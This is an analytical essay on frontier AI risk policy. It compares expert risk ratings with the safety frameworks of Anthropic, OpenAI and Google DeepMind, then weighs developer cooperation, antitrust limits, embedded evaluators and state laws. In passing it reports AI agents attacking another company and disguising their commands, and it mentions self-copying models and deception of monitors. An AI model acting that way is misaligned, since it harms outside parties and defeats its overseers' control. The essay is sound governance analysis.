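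Under business as usual, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. With pragmatic mitigations, the mean severity of every risk fell by 0.36 to 0.53 points, but five risks still had more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. Three were at 12% (dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, and environmental harm) and two were at 11% (power centralisation, and inequality and unemployment). None of the 24 fell below 5%.

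### How far to trust the ratings

These estimates are opinions, and they probably lean pessimistic. People who agree to fill in a long survey about AI risk may be more concerned than their colleagues, and subject specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than forecasters with good track records do. Combining the 18 risks as if they were independent would also be wrong, because many of them overlap or share causes. If they were independent and each had a 10% probability, at least one catastrophe would be about 85% likely. Saeri and colleagues did not ask for a combined figure.

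The ranking is probably more reliable than the percentages, but mean severity is a poor way to rank catastrophes. It treats every step on the five-level scale as equal, although each level represents far more harm than the one below it. Suppose one risk is certain to cost $1 billion (level 4), and another has an even chance of costing $10 million (level 3) or $1 trillion (level 5). Both have a mean severity of 4, but the expected loss from the second is about 500 times as large.

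The chance of catastrophe is therefore a better guide for a framework about extreme harm. By that measure, false information looks less urgent than weapons and cyberattacks. Power centralisation and competitive dynamics rank much closer to the top, and their intervals overlap with those of the two leading risks.

Another problem is that different people rated different risks. Eighty claimed expertise in power centralisation and only 34 in environmental harm, and people may choose a field because it already worries them. One question avoids this problem because every expert could choose three top concerns from the whole list. Weapons and cyberattacks ranked first, chosen by 26.8% of the experts, and power centralisation ranked second, with 23.5%. Disinformation and influence, loss of consensus reality (people no longer agreeing on basic facts) and dangerous capabilities followed, each with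 about 22%. Competitive dynamics and false information were not in the top five, so power centralisation has the strongest case for a high rank among the structural risks.

The study is less informative about tractability because Saeri and colleagues did not ask how easy each risk would be to reduce. They point out that a risk may fall sharply between the scenarios because experts think it is easy to reduce, because people are already reducing it, or because it started high and had further to fall.

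Dividing each fall in probability by its starting value partly corrects for the higher start. On that basis, pragmatic efforts would remove about 58% of the chance of catastrophe from competitive dynamics, 44% from dangerous capabilities, 43% from weapons and cyberattacks, and 39% from power centralisation. These figures are rough because the study described the mitigations in one sentence, and the experts may have imagined quite different policies. But they suggest that competitive dynamics are among the easier risks to reduce when companies and governments all act, even though one company can do little about them alone.

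### What the three frameworks cover

Anthropic's current framework dates from July 2026, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) from April 2026, and OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) from April 2025. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it would revise its framework, but its *Path to Astra*, published in September, still used the 2025 threshold to judge the model.

The table below shows the five most severe risks, along with misalignment and the two other risks whose chance of catastrophe stayed above 10%. A dash means the company lists neither a threshold nor a dedicated safeguard, although it may mention the risk in passing.

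| Risk | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | Threshold | Threshold | Threshold |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | Threshold for chemical and biological weapons | Threshold | Threshold |
| Competitive dynamics | Commitments that depend on rivals | Mention | Mention |
| Power centralisation | – | – | – |
| False information | – | – | – |
| Misalignment | Threshold | Safeguards, triggered by the cyber threshold | Threshold |
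| Environmental harm | – | – | – |
| Inequality and unemployment | – | – | – |

All three companies set thresholds for dangerous capabilities and for at least some weapons, but none sets one for competitive dynamics, power centralisation or false information. Google DeepMind warns that models able to speed up AI research could increase "structural risks", though it uses the term only in a general sense.

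The marks for competitive dynamics are generous, because companies mostly bring up competitors to explain when they might relax their own safeguards, as the GovAI study of marginal risk found. OpenAI gets a mention for a clause of that kind, and Google DeepMind gets one for saying that some protections do society much less good unless the whole industry adopts them. Only Anthropic promises to do something about a race, and its promise applies under narrow conditions.

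OpenAI's safety framework covers misalignment less fully than it appears to. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an online critique, points out that only the cyber category triggers safeguards against a misaligned model. At the lower of the framework's two thresholds, a model that greatly sped up OpenAI's research but was no better at hacking would need only tighter security. OpenAI has since gone beyond its framework and now monitors all reinforcement learning and testing in which its stronger models use tools.

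Misalignment and power centralisation are the most informative pair to compare. The experts gave misalignment about a 17% chance of catastrophe under business as usual and 9% with mitigations, compared with 18% and 11% for power centralisation. Despite these similar estimates, all three companies have thresholds or safeguards for misalignment and none has either for power centralisation. A single developer can do much more about misalignment, because it can retrain its own model but can't stop states and employers from needing fewer people. This is good evidence that tractability affects what gets into a framework.

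Tractability alone doesn't get a risk into a safety document, though. A developer can do a lot about users who rely too heavily on its chatbot, for example by making it flatter them less. But the experts ranked overreliance and unsafe use only 20th of 24 risks by severity, and none of the three companies has a threshold for it. The companies seem to consider only harms they regard as severe, then choose among those partly by what they can do with a model.

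Three frameworks are also weaker evidence than they appear, because the companies borrow from one another. OpenAI acknowledges that Meta's framework influenced its criteria for choosing risks and that some of its reporting follows Anthropic's. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* covers twelve developers and lists capability thresholds first among the elements their policies share. If the first few companies had organised their policies around social outcomes, later ones might have copied that instead.

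### The companies' own rules for choosing

In Google DeepMind's 2025 safety plan, Shah and colleagues leave out accidents mainly because severe ones are less likely. They leave out structural risks because these are less tractable. Structural risks often need individual solutions, which may require new norms or institutions, so they are much harder for a developer to address. Shah and colleagues don't claim that structural risks are less severe. They add that their technical work could still help, since a regulator can only require models to follow a rule if developers know how to train models to follow it.

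Google DeepMind's framework uses a narrower rule. The company identifies the main ways a model could cause severe harm, then sets each threshold at the minimum abilities a model would need to cause it. This works well for weapons but not for an AI race, which isn't an ability of any model, or for job losses, which can grow as thousands of employers adopt a model no more capable than last year's. It also works badly for false information, because a more capable model may make fewer errors, yet a capability threshold requires more protection as ability rises.

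Google DeepMind considers more than severity when it sets safeguards, even for the risks it lists. It accepts that well-resourced states might want to steal a model very good at cyberattacks, but it recommends security only somewhat above RAND's SL2, the level meant for opportunistic professionals, because defenders can adapt and stronger security would slow innovation. For a model that could replace any of its AI research teams at a similar cost, it recommends SL4 but insists that the whole field must adopt that level.

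OpenAI publishes five criteria for the risks it tracks most closely:

- Plausible: someone can identify a way for the ability to lead to severe harm.
- Measurable: tests of the ability closely track the potential for that harm.
- Severe: the harm could kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cost hundreds of billions of dollars.
- Net new: nobody could have caused the harm at that scale, or at that cost, with the tools of 2021.
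- Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm at once, or nobody has a feasible way to repair it.

The "plausible" and "severe" criteria are about severity, and the "measurable" criterion is closer to tractability, because a company can more easily guard against a danger it can test for. The other two criteria would exclude some very large harms. For example, a fall in labour's share of income could cost workers hundreds of billions of dollars, but it would probably fail the last criterion because it happens gradually and taxes could repair some of the damage.

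Power centralisation comes closer to qualifying. For example, a company might use its models to gain lasting control over a government. That is plausible enough to plan for, would be severe, might be irreversible, and could depend on AI that did not exist in 2021. The main obstacle is measurement, since testing a model can't show what its owners intend to do with it.

OpenAI uses the term "research categories" for severe risks that don't yet meet all five criteria. These include nuclear weapons and models that copy themselves without permission. OpenAI promises to develop better tests for these risks and, where feasible, to publish summaries of its findings. None of the five research categories is a structural risk.

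Persuasion is the clearest case of two companies choosing differently. OpenAI tracked it as a risk until April 2025, then removed it, saying it did not fit the criteria. Under *Our updated Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI instead handles persuasion through its rules for how models should behave, limits on political use and investigations of misuse. Five months later, Google DeepMind added a category for harmful manipulation and said it had built new tests with human participants, according to Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025).

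In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Zvi Mowshowitz finds OpenAI's reasoning unconvincing. OpenAI's earlier "Critical" threshold described a model that could persuade almost anyone to act on a belief it had given them. Mowshowitz accepts that society would have to respond to such a model too, but does not think this excuses the developer. Persuasion would at least have suited the research categories, which are for abilities that are hard to measure. Google DeepMind did something similar by calling its threshold exploratory.

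### Are the companies dividing up the work sensibly?

The most favourable explanation for the missing risks is that each organisation works on what it does best. A developer knows how to train models, and a finance ministry knows how to design taxes. If a developer set a threshold for unemployment and a model reached it, the developer might have no good safeguard except withholding a product that its rivals would sell anyway.

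The experts in the Delphi study only partly support this division. For nearly all of the 24 risks, they gave developers of general-purpose AI a high share of responsibility, alongside governments, regulators and standards bodies. But Saeri and colleagues defined responsibility as a mixture of who can act, who should act and who contributes to the harm. An expert could therefore give a developer a high rating for causing a problem it is badly placed to solve.

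If the companies really are dividing up the work, they should say which risks they are leaving to others and help them act, for instance by sharing data on how employers use their models. The division-of-work explanation would be much less convincing if the companies left a risk to governments and then lobbied against government action on it. It is weakest for power centralisation, because the developer may be the one gaining the power.

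### Can companies only track what they can measure?

OpenAI gives measurability as one of its reasons. Google DeepMind's new tests for manipulation fit the idea that better tests make new thresholds possible, but the company may instead have built the tests because it wanted a manipulation threshold.

Environmental harm counts against the idea that safety documents follow tractability. A developer can easily measure its data centres' electricity use and has considerable control over it, but none of the three frameworks has a threshold for it. Statistical agencies also measure labour's share of income every quarter. The companies seem to set thresholds only for dangers they can detect by testing a model before release, which is a much narrower requirement than tractability.

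They don't apply even this requirement consistently. One of OpenAI's tests for self-improving AI is whether, for several months, new generations of models arrive in a fifth of the time they would have taken in 2024. Google DeepMind judges whether AI is speeding up research partly from information about its own progress. Both companies measure events in the world rather than a model's answers in a test. They could set similar thresholds for concentration of power, such as the share of the world's AI computing that one company controls. That measure would be crude, but so are some of the biological tests companies already use.

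Measurability would better explain which risks safety documents cover if companies regularly added a risk soon after researchers found a good way to measure it. That explanation would be weaker if good measures of concentrated power appeared and no company used them.

### Legal definitions

Companies may also write about risks because the law covers them. In May, OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to explain how it meets new legal requirements, including California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models. The document covers cyberattacks, several kinds of weapon, harmful manipulation and loss of control. A year earlier, OpenAI had removed persuasion, a risk closely related to harmful manipulation, from its own separate framework.

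This suggests that the law can widen a company's list, but it doesn't explain how the lists began. Anthropic's first policy, published in 2023, and OpenAI's current framework both came out before California passed its law and the EU finished its code. Lawmakers may have taken some of their categories from the companies. The law could still help keep structural harms off the lists, because California defines a catastrophic risk in terms of a single incident, which excludes a slow loss of wages or influence.

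If a large market required developers to assess their effect on employment or on the concentration of power, that would clearly test how much legal definitions shape safety documents. If developers set thresholds for those risks within a year, the legal definitions would probably be a large part of the reason.

### Commercial interest

A threshold for power centralisation could require a company to limit its own success. A threshold for job losses could discourage the many customers who want the product so they can get the same work done with fewer people. By contrast, a company loses few customers by preventing its model from helping a terrorist, and stopping its agent from breaking into other companies makes the product easier to sell.

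Companies do list and carry out some safety work that is expensive or slows them down, though. OpenAI estimates that its expanded monitoring adds about 20% to the computing needed to run the models it monitors, and says that the new security standards delayed its research and cost a great deal. But OpenAI took these measures after its agents had attacked another company, when doing nothing could also have been very expensive.

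Commercial interest and low tractability would both explain the gap for jobs, so jobs can't show which explanation is right. A more useful case is a measure that one developer could take alone but that would lose it sales, such as promising not to use its best models to gain political influence. If companies left such measures out of their safety documents even when they were easy to carry out, commercial interest would be the better explanation. Evidence that managers rejected a new category proposed by staff for business reasons would be stronger still. Without that kind of evidence, commercial interest remains a plausible part of the explanation, particularly for power.

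### Coverage in other documents

Companies also deal with risks outside their frameworks. Google DeepMind says in its overview of frontier safety that Google's other practices address risks the framework doesn't cover. Anthropic publishes economic data and research on how Claude can distort users' judgement. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls for collective action among developers, with government support, so that safety can keep pace with capability. OpenAI therefore gives competitive dynamics more attention than its framework suggests.

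A developer may still be addressing a severe and tractable risk that its framework leaves out. Anthropic's framework has four thresholds and no separate one for cyberattacks, but the company has restricted access to the models that are best at them.

But these other documents usually commit a company to less. Even if Anthropic's economic data showed junior workers losing jobs twice as fast as the year before, the company would not have to change anything. Readers can judge this explanation by checking whether a document states a result that would oblige the company to act. A usage policy may pass this test, because a user who breaks it can lose access, but an economic report or a policy proposal generally won't, however good the research is.

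Several of OpenAI's recent documents add detail on risks the company already covered. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* sets out the evidence a company should have before it continues a large training run. *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, organises OpenAI's safeguards for released models around misuse and misalignment. That focus is understandable after the summer's attack, but power centralisation and inequality still have no comparable safeguards.

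The money, staff and computing that a company devotes to each risk would show its priorities better than any of these documents. A company could publish a weak paragraph on jobs while having a strong team researching the subject, or set a detailed threshold for a risk that only two people work on.

The evidence so far suggests that this pattern arises mainly because companies built their frameworks around tests of individual models. Their expertise is in models, so this was a reasonable place to start, and it made weapons and misalignment natural subjects. This focus on model tests explains less well why no company has added even a research category for concentrated power, when two of them already use observed events as thresholds for automated research.

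### When attention should follow tractability

A developer deciding where to put its next safety team should consider tractability as well as severity, because the benefit of the work is roughly the size of the risk multiplied by the share of it that the team can remove. Suppose a team could remove 5% of the risk of catastrophe from misalignment, or 0.5% of the risk from power centralisation. Using the experts' figures of 17% for misalignment and 18% for power centralisation, the team would lower the chance of catastrophe by 0.85 percentage points if it worked on misalignment and by 0.09 if it worked on power centralisation. If the two catastrophes are equally bad, the developer should choose misalignment.

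That calculation can mislead if it leaves out a company's influence on others. Suppose the same team could instead make it two percentage points more likely that everyone adopts pragmatic measures against racing. According to the experts, those measures would cut the chance of catastrophe by 9.6 points, so the team could expect to cut it by about 0.19 points. That is less than the gain from work on misalignment but twice the gain from work on power, and it comes from a risk that one developer can do very little about directly.

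Tractability is also a poor guide when nobody has tried to reduce a risk, because a problem can look hopeless for lack of research. A company can reasonably spend a little to find out whether such a risk can be reduced, as OpenAI does with its research categories. It should give extra attention to any danger that comes from its own power, even if that danger is hard to reduce, because outsiders can't see what it does with its unreleased models.

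Severity should come first when a company tells the public about risks, which is different from choosing where to work. A reader who finds long chapters on weapons and nothing on concentrated power may conclude that experts worry much less about power, which the Delphi study contradicts. A company could prevent this misunderstanding with one page that lists the severe risks for which it has no safeguard, explains why, and names who it thinks should act. Google DeepMind already does part of this when it says that the whole field must adopt SL4 security for models that can automate AI research.

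## Agreements between developers and the limits of competition law

Developers could agree on measures that protect people only if the whole field adopts them, such as stronger security. They already share some warnings and have tested each other's models. US competition law is an obstacle to closer cooperation, especially an agreement to slow down AI development.

| Agreement | What it mainly addresses | What keeps a member to it |
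|---|---|---|
| Sharing threat information | Misuse and theft of models | A company that shares nothing may stop getting the others' warnings |
| Testing each other's models | Misalignment and weak safeguards | Each gets useful criticism, and either can publish what it finds |
| Common safety standards | Misuse, misalignment and accidents | Customers and insurers can ask whether a company complies |
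| Mutual inspection | Broken promises about any of these | Inspectors can report a breach |
| Limits on pace | Careless work caused by racing | The others may speed up again if one cheats |

Agreements further down the table are more contentious, because a company gives up more by keeping to them and gains more by cheating while its rivals comply.

### Threat information and the Frontier Model Forum

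Suppose a criminal group opens accounts with five developers, and each has a 40% chance of spotting it. If the companies don't share what they learn, the group keeps at least one account 99% of the time, because it loses them all only when all five spot it. If a single warning lets all five close the accounts, the group keeps its accounts only when nobody spots it, which happens about 8% of the time. This assumes that the companies can recognise the group under different names and that no open-weight model would suit the group equally well.

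The main channel for such warnings is the Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. It runs a fund for independent safety research, and in March 2025 it announced an agreement among members to share information. Felstead (2025) notes in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that the public knows very little about how the sharing works, so its effect is hard to judge.

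The Forum has made little progress on stopping rivals from copying models through distillation. In testimony quoted in Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, the Forum's executive director, Chris Meserole, said that because of competition law, members had been cautious even about discussing how to identify distillation and had not discussed how to counter it. Each company sees only some of the accounts involved, so none can see a whole campaign.

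Meserole also testified that American models once led foreign ones by 12 to 18 months, and that distillation had helped cut the lead to four to six months. By the earlier formula, good safeguards would remove 48% of the two-year misuse risk with a 12-month lead, compared with 16% with a four-month lead. Sharing information wouldn't restore the whole lead, since foreign developers also improve through their own research. But it is the least contentious agreement in the table, and it could still do a lot to reduce misuse.

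### Joint tests and common standards

In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each ran internal safety tests on the other's public models and published the results. Anthropic found that OpenAI's reasoning models behaved about as well as its own or better, but two of OpenAI's general chat models were too willing to help with harmful requests. OpenAI found that Anthropic's Claude models often declined to answer factual questions when unsure, while its own models answered more often and made more mistakes.

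Both companies therefore learned something useful. But the models were already on sale, as Felstead points out, so the tests came too late to affect the decision to release them. Neither company was obliged to repeat the tests. A standing agreement to test models before release would be more useful but also more awkward, because each company would learn what its rival was about to sell.

Anthropic's promises to match its rivals depend on evidence about their safeguards, and it rarely has that evidence. Common standards would help. If every developer reported its security against the same scale, each could at least see what the others claimed to have done. But a company could still interpret the standard generously, so someone has to check the claims.

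### Evaluators inside the company

Amodei proposed embedded evaluators, outsiders with access like an employee's, who would check a company's safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess the alignment of models during and after training.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had begun receiving such access. Six METR employees have company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consultancy Accenture. It has held early talks with Hugging Face. Anthropic says evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate.

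The terms have improved. Under an earlier arrangement, METR staff saw only Anthropic's internal risk report for a review METR published on 20 October, and Anthropic could veto publication. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, say the company removed nothing. For the first assessment with high access, METR could at least disclose whether Anthropic had cut anything and whether the cuts mattered.

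METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. That is a legitimate reason, because a report that helped rivals go faster would defeat its own purpose. But because of the redactions, readers have to take METR's word for much of the argument.

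METR nevertheless disagreed with Anthropic in public. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

Amodei cites bank supervision as a precedent, since supervisors sometimes work inside the banks they oversee. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, replies that banks accept this because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines. Without that power, Karpf expects evaluators to end up like Arthur Andersen, the auditor that failed to stop the fraud at Enron. Pay is another problem. Karpf has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000, and an evaluator who does similar work in the same office for a fifth of that will probably apply for one.

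Karpf is right that METR can't force Anthropic to do anything and that Anthropic could end the arrangement. Still, an evaluator without legal powers can tell rivals whether a company is keeping its word, and rivals would notice if the company suddenly asked the evaluator to leave. Such evaluators can support an agreement on pace only if every member admits them, because METR's staff at Anthropic can't see what another developer is training.

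### Why rivals may slow down separately but not together

Two bakeries in a small town can each decide to close on Sundays, even if one copies the other. If the owners agree that both will close, they may be breaking the law, because customers lose a choice that competition would have given them.

In the United States, Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the "rule of reason", which weighs the benefits to competition against the harm. But they usually treat agreements to fix prices, divide markets or restrict output as illegal "per se", so the companies can't defend them by showing good reasons. A joint pause is, on its face, an agreement to restrict output.

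How risky a pause is depends on its design. Felstead examines a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, in which a developer pauses when its model fails a test for dangerous abilities, and the others pause similar work until everyone has dealt with the problem. It comes in four versions:

- Each company decides for itself, under public pressure. There is no agreement, so there is little legal risk.
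- The companies sign a contract to pause. A court could well find this illegal per se.
- Each company signs separately with the same auditor, who tells all of them when to pause. This is easier to defend, though one company's failed test still stops another company's work.
- A law requires the pause. Companies that obey it aren't conspiring.

In its charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with, and start assisting, any safety-conscious project that came close to building AGI first. OpenAI could decide to stop competing on its own, but assisting would presumably need the other project's consent, and Felstead thinks doing both might count as an illegal agreement.

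A safety motive may not protect an agreement between developers from competition law. In 1978 an association of engineers told the US Supreme Court that it had banned competitive bidding because price competition would lead to dangerous buildings, and the court rejected this defence. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, acknowledges that judges might be more lenient about AI, since the danger is catastrophic and falls mostly on people outside any transaction. But a company's lawyers also have to consider the cost of losing. The federal government, state attorneys general and private customers can all sue, and successful private plaintiffs recover three times their losses, so $100 million of harm to them would cost the companies $300 million.

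Felstead also identifies a dilemma in designing a pause. Firm commitments, duties for companies to notify each other, inspections and penalties for cheating would make it work, but would also be the best evidence that the companies had made an agreement.

### The subscribers' lawsuit

On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei's first essay on slowing down, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini filed a class action against Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. They want to represent all paying subscribers in the country. They argue that the companies agreed to develop AI more slowly than they would have under competition, and that this reduces the value of a subscription (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*).

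The plaintiffs rely mainly on public statements. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all responded favourably to Amodei's proposals on the day he published them. The plaintiffs also cite the July letter on pacing, in which senior employees of several developers acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" their work.

The plaintiffs object to competitors making a private deal. They don't object to a company slowing down by itself, or to companies asking Congress for regulation or an exemption.

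The case appears to be pending, with no ruling reported by early December. The evidence in the news reports looks thin, because praising a proposal isn't the same as committing to it, and Amodei had asked the government to permit talks between the companies. The plaintiffs would have a stronger case if they found private messages in which the companies agreed on who would delay what.

On the plaintiffs' own argument, Anthropic's later decision to delay a training run by six weeks was lawful if the company made it alone. It is less clear whether the conditional pause that Irving proposes would be lawful. A company can stop training and watch what its rivals do, but if it publicly offers to stay paused as long as they pause too, and they accept, a court might call that an agreement.

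### Four ways to permit cooperation

Federal agencies could explain what they consider legal. The Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in late 2024, and have since asked for comments on a replacement. A company can also ask the Department whether it would challenge a particular plan, and the Department answers in a business review letter. Most of the competition experts surveyed for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an antitrust exemption, but many welcomed guidance or business review letters. Miller, in *4 Paths to AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, thinks companies already have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests.

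Letters often take months, though, and Just Security points out that an agency's opinion doesn't stop customers or states from suing. Companies had similar worries about sharing warnings of cyberattacks. The agencies told them in 2014 that competition law should not be an obstacle, but enough doubt remained that Congress passed an exemption the following year.

A new statute could do the same for AI. The *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), a bipartisan U.S. Senate bill introduced in July, would protect sharing information or assistance about certain AI risks and agreeing to delay or limit AI to reduce them. The risks it covers are theft and distillation by hostile states, help with weapons, disruption of critical infrastructure, loss of control over an AI system, dangerous self-improvement, and unauthorised access to models.

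The bill includes safeguards. Companies that agree on a delay would have to notify the Department of Justice first. If sued, they would have to prove that they acted in good faith and that no more than an insubstantial part of their conduct had any other purpose. The Attorney General could also ask a court to stop a well-meant agreement that was likely to increase the risks overall.

Two details of the bill deserve more scrutiny. First, the companies would have to notify the Department but would not need its approval, and the bill would keep the notice secret from the public. Second, the bill's explicit statement that price-fixing, dividing markets and boycotts remain illegal applies only to sharing information. For agreed delays, the bill relies on the test of purpose. That test should catch an ordinary cartel, but it would be simple to apply the same list to agreed delays too.

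Even with the bill, a company could be sued and would have to prove its motives to win. Cautious lawyers might therefore keep advising against a pause, though they would have less reason to worry about sharing warnings.

Officials could also bring the companies together. Amodei suggested that the government mediate safety talks or at least issue a narrow waiver for them. An official's presence doesn't by itself make an agreement legal, so the waiver would matter more than the mediation. Officials could instead consult each company separately and then set a rule, so the companies wouldn't need to make an agreement among themselves.

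The last option is an independent body that sets safety standards. US law directs courts to judge the work of such bodies under the rule of reason, and Felstead suggests that a shared auditor might qualify as one. Such a body would be well suited to technical questions, such as how to seal off a test environment, but less well suited to limiting pace, because a standard requiring every developer to wait 60 days looks very much like an agreement to restrict output. One of the Chamber's experts warned that industries have often set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety.

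These options fit different agreements. Guidance would probably be enough for joint tests, and the cybersecurity exemption is a good precedent for sharing threat information. For limits on pace, a legal requirement would be better than letting developers agree on them, since it would also bind companies that didn't want to join.

### Would an exemption protect the public or the incumbents?

Felstead argues that competition law should accommodate useful cooperation between developers, because fear of a lawsuit can stop it even when a court would have allowed it. Companies already have commercial reasons to neglect safety, and legal doubt adds another. In an earlier essay for Lawfare, Felstead proposed safe harbours for safety work, perhaps modelled on the cybersecurity exemption. Felstead wants a narrow mechanism with conditions that exclude ordinary collusion, not a general release from competition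 law.

Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the companies' request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse" and propose a structure for safety talks in the meantime. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, speaking personally, was also suspicious, objecting that the companies want new regulations as well as an exemption (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). He said the regulations would be "barriers to entry that will insulate their incumbency from challenge", and that the exemption would let the companies coordinate behind those barriers.

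Ferguson's argument is strongest against combining regulation with an agreement between developers. A voluntary pause with no new regulation would help newcomers, because they could catch up while the leaders paused. But suppose a safety rule costs every developer $200 million a year. A company with $20 billion in revenue would spend 1% of it on compliance, while one with $400 million would spend half. If the large companies could also agree on when to release new models, they would have little to fear from smaller competitors or from each other.

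The suspicion makes less sense for shared warnings about attackers, which do little to keep newcomers out if newcomers get them too. The Senate bill would protect small developers as well as large ones. The Forum has no start-ups among its members and could help by admitting some.

Felstead and the critics both reject a broad exemption, but they disagree about whether Congress and the agencies could stop a narrow one from expanding. The critics currently have more political support. Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, said there was "no world" in which he would agree to an exemption for such powerful companies, and Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that the administration is also hostile to the idea.

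### What agreements between developers cannot reach

An agreement binds only the companies that join it. Hoffman (2026), in *An 'AI OPEC' is unlikely*, writes that Mark Zuckerberg does not want to join a pact to slow down, even though his company, Meta, belongs to the Frontier Model Forum. SpaceXAI and China's leading developers are not members of the Forum.

An agreement can still reduce misalignment risk if only some developers join. In the example with five developers that each pose a 2% risk, the total falls from 9.6% to 5.9% if four of them halve their own risk. If the fifth takes advantage of their restraint by rushing and doubles its risk to 4%, the total is 7.8%. With misuse, one capable developer outside the agreement may be enough to undo its benefit.

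Open-weight models are even harder to address through agreements. Developers can agree to make distillation more difficult or to withhold the weights of future models, but neither step affects models already released. Chinese companies publish many of the best open-weight models, and they have no obvious reason to join an American agreement whose stated purpose is to keep them behind.

Agreements between developers cannot address most structural harms and could make some of them worse. If developers jointly refused to sell models that replace clerks, they would be restricting output to keep up the price of clerical work. The Senate bill would not protect them, because its list of risks includes neither unemployment nor concentrated power. Close cooperation among a few very large companies would itself concentrate power, and outsiders would have to trust them not to use their safety meetings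 to protect their own position.

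## What governments and international bodies could take on

A law can bind every company that does business in a country, unlike an agreement between developers. Governments can also tax employers, block mergers and prosecute fraud. But their authority mostly stops at the border, and they may act too late.

The table lists the risks that developers can't handle alone and the bodies best placed to address them. It shows whether each body has authority over everyone who matters, knows enough, can enforce its decisions, and can act quickly enough.

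| Remaining risk | Best-placed bodies | Authority | Knowledge | Power | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse of models that anyone can download | Export-control agencies | Over chips, not published weights | Partial | Strong over sellers, weak over smugglers | Weeks to months |
| Misalignment at a careless developer | A national or EU regulator | Over companies in its market | Depends on what developers disclose | Strong in the EU, weak in the US | Months to years |
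| Racing between countries | The US and Chinese governments | Over most frontier developers | Poor without inspections | Each can only retaliate | Probably years |
| Accidents | Courts, insurers, incident-reporting bodies | Over most companies involved | Good after the event | Strong if the company can pay | Days for reports, years for courts |
| Job losses and labour's falling share of income | Legislatures, tax and labour agencies | Over every employer in the country | Good statistics, poor forecasts | Strong | Months to years |
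| Concentrated power | Competition authorities, courts, legislatures | Over companies, less over the state itself | Partial | Strong on paper | Years |
| Fakes and lost trust | Election and media regulators | Over campaigns and broadcasters, rarely foreigners | Partial | Moderate | Days to months |

### What three laws require

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act and code of practice |
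|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 |
| Main risks named | Weapons of mass destruction, serious crimes by unsupervised AI, loss of control | Much the same | Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control, harmful manipulation |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
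| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| Can officials withdraw a model? | No | No | Yes |

The California law covers companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations, and most of its duties apply only to those with revenue above $500 million a year. According to AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), these larger companies must publish a safety framework and follow it. They must also regularly send the state a summary of any assessments they have made of catastrophic risks from using their own models internally. That duty is useful because a model can cause harm without being released, as happened when a prototype that OpenAI never planned to release led the attack on Hugging Face.

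Each company still decides what to promise in its framework. It can replace a strong promise with a weaker one if it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days. California can fine a company for breaking a promise, but it couldn't have stopped Anthropic from dropping its promise to pause. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes the approach as starting with transparency and building evidence for later regulation.

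The evidence may have large gaps, though. Under SB 53, OpenAI might not have had to report the Hugging Face attack. The law treats four kinds of event as critical safety incidents. The attack involved no theft of weights or loss of control that injured someone, and it fell far short of a catastrophe, which the law defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The fourth kind is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Some agents did disguise their commands, but OpenAI could have argued that this was on too small a scale to count.

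Legislators created part of the gap in incident reporting. An analysis for the California State Assembly records that amendments narrowed the definition of some kinds of critical incident to events that result in actual harm. This spares companies paperwork, but it also hides near misses, which often reveal a danger before it causes harm.

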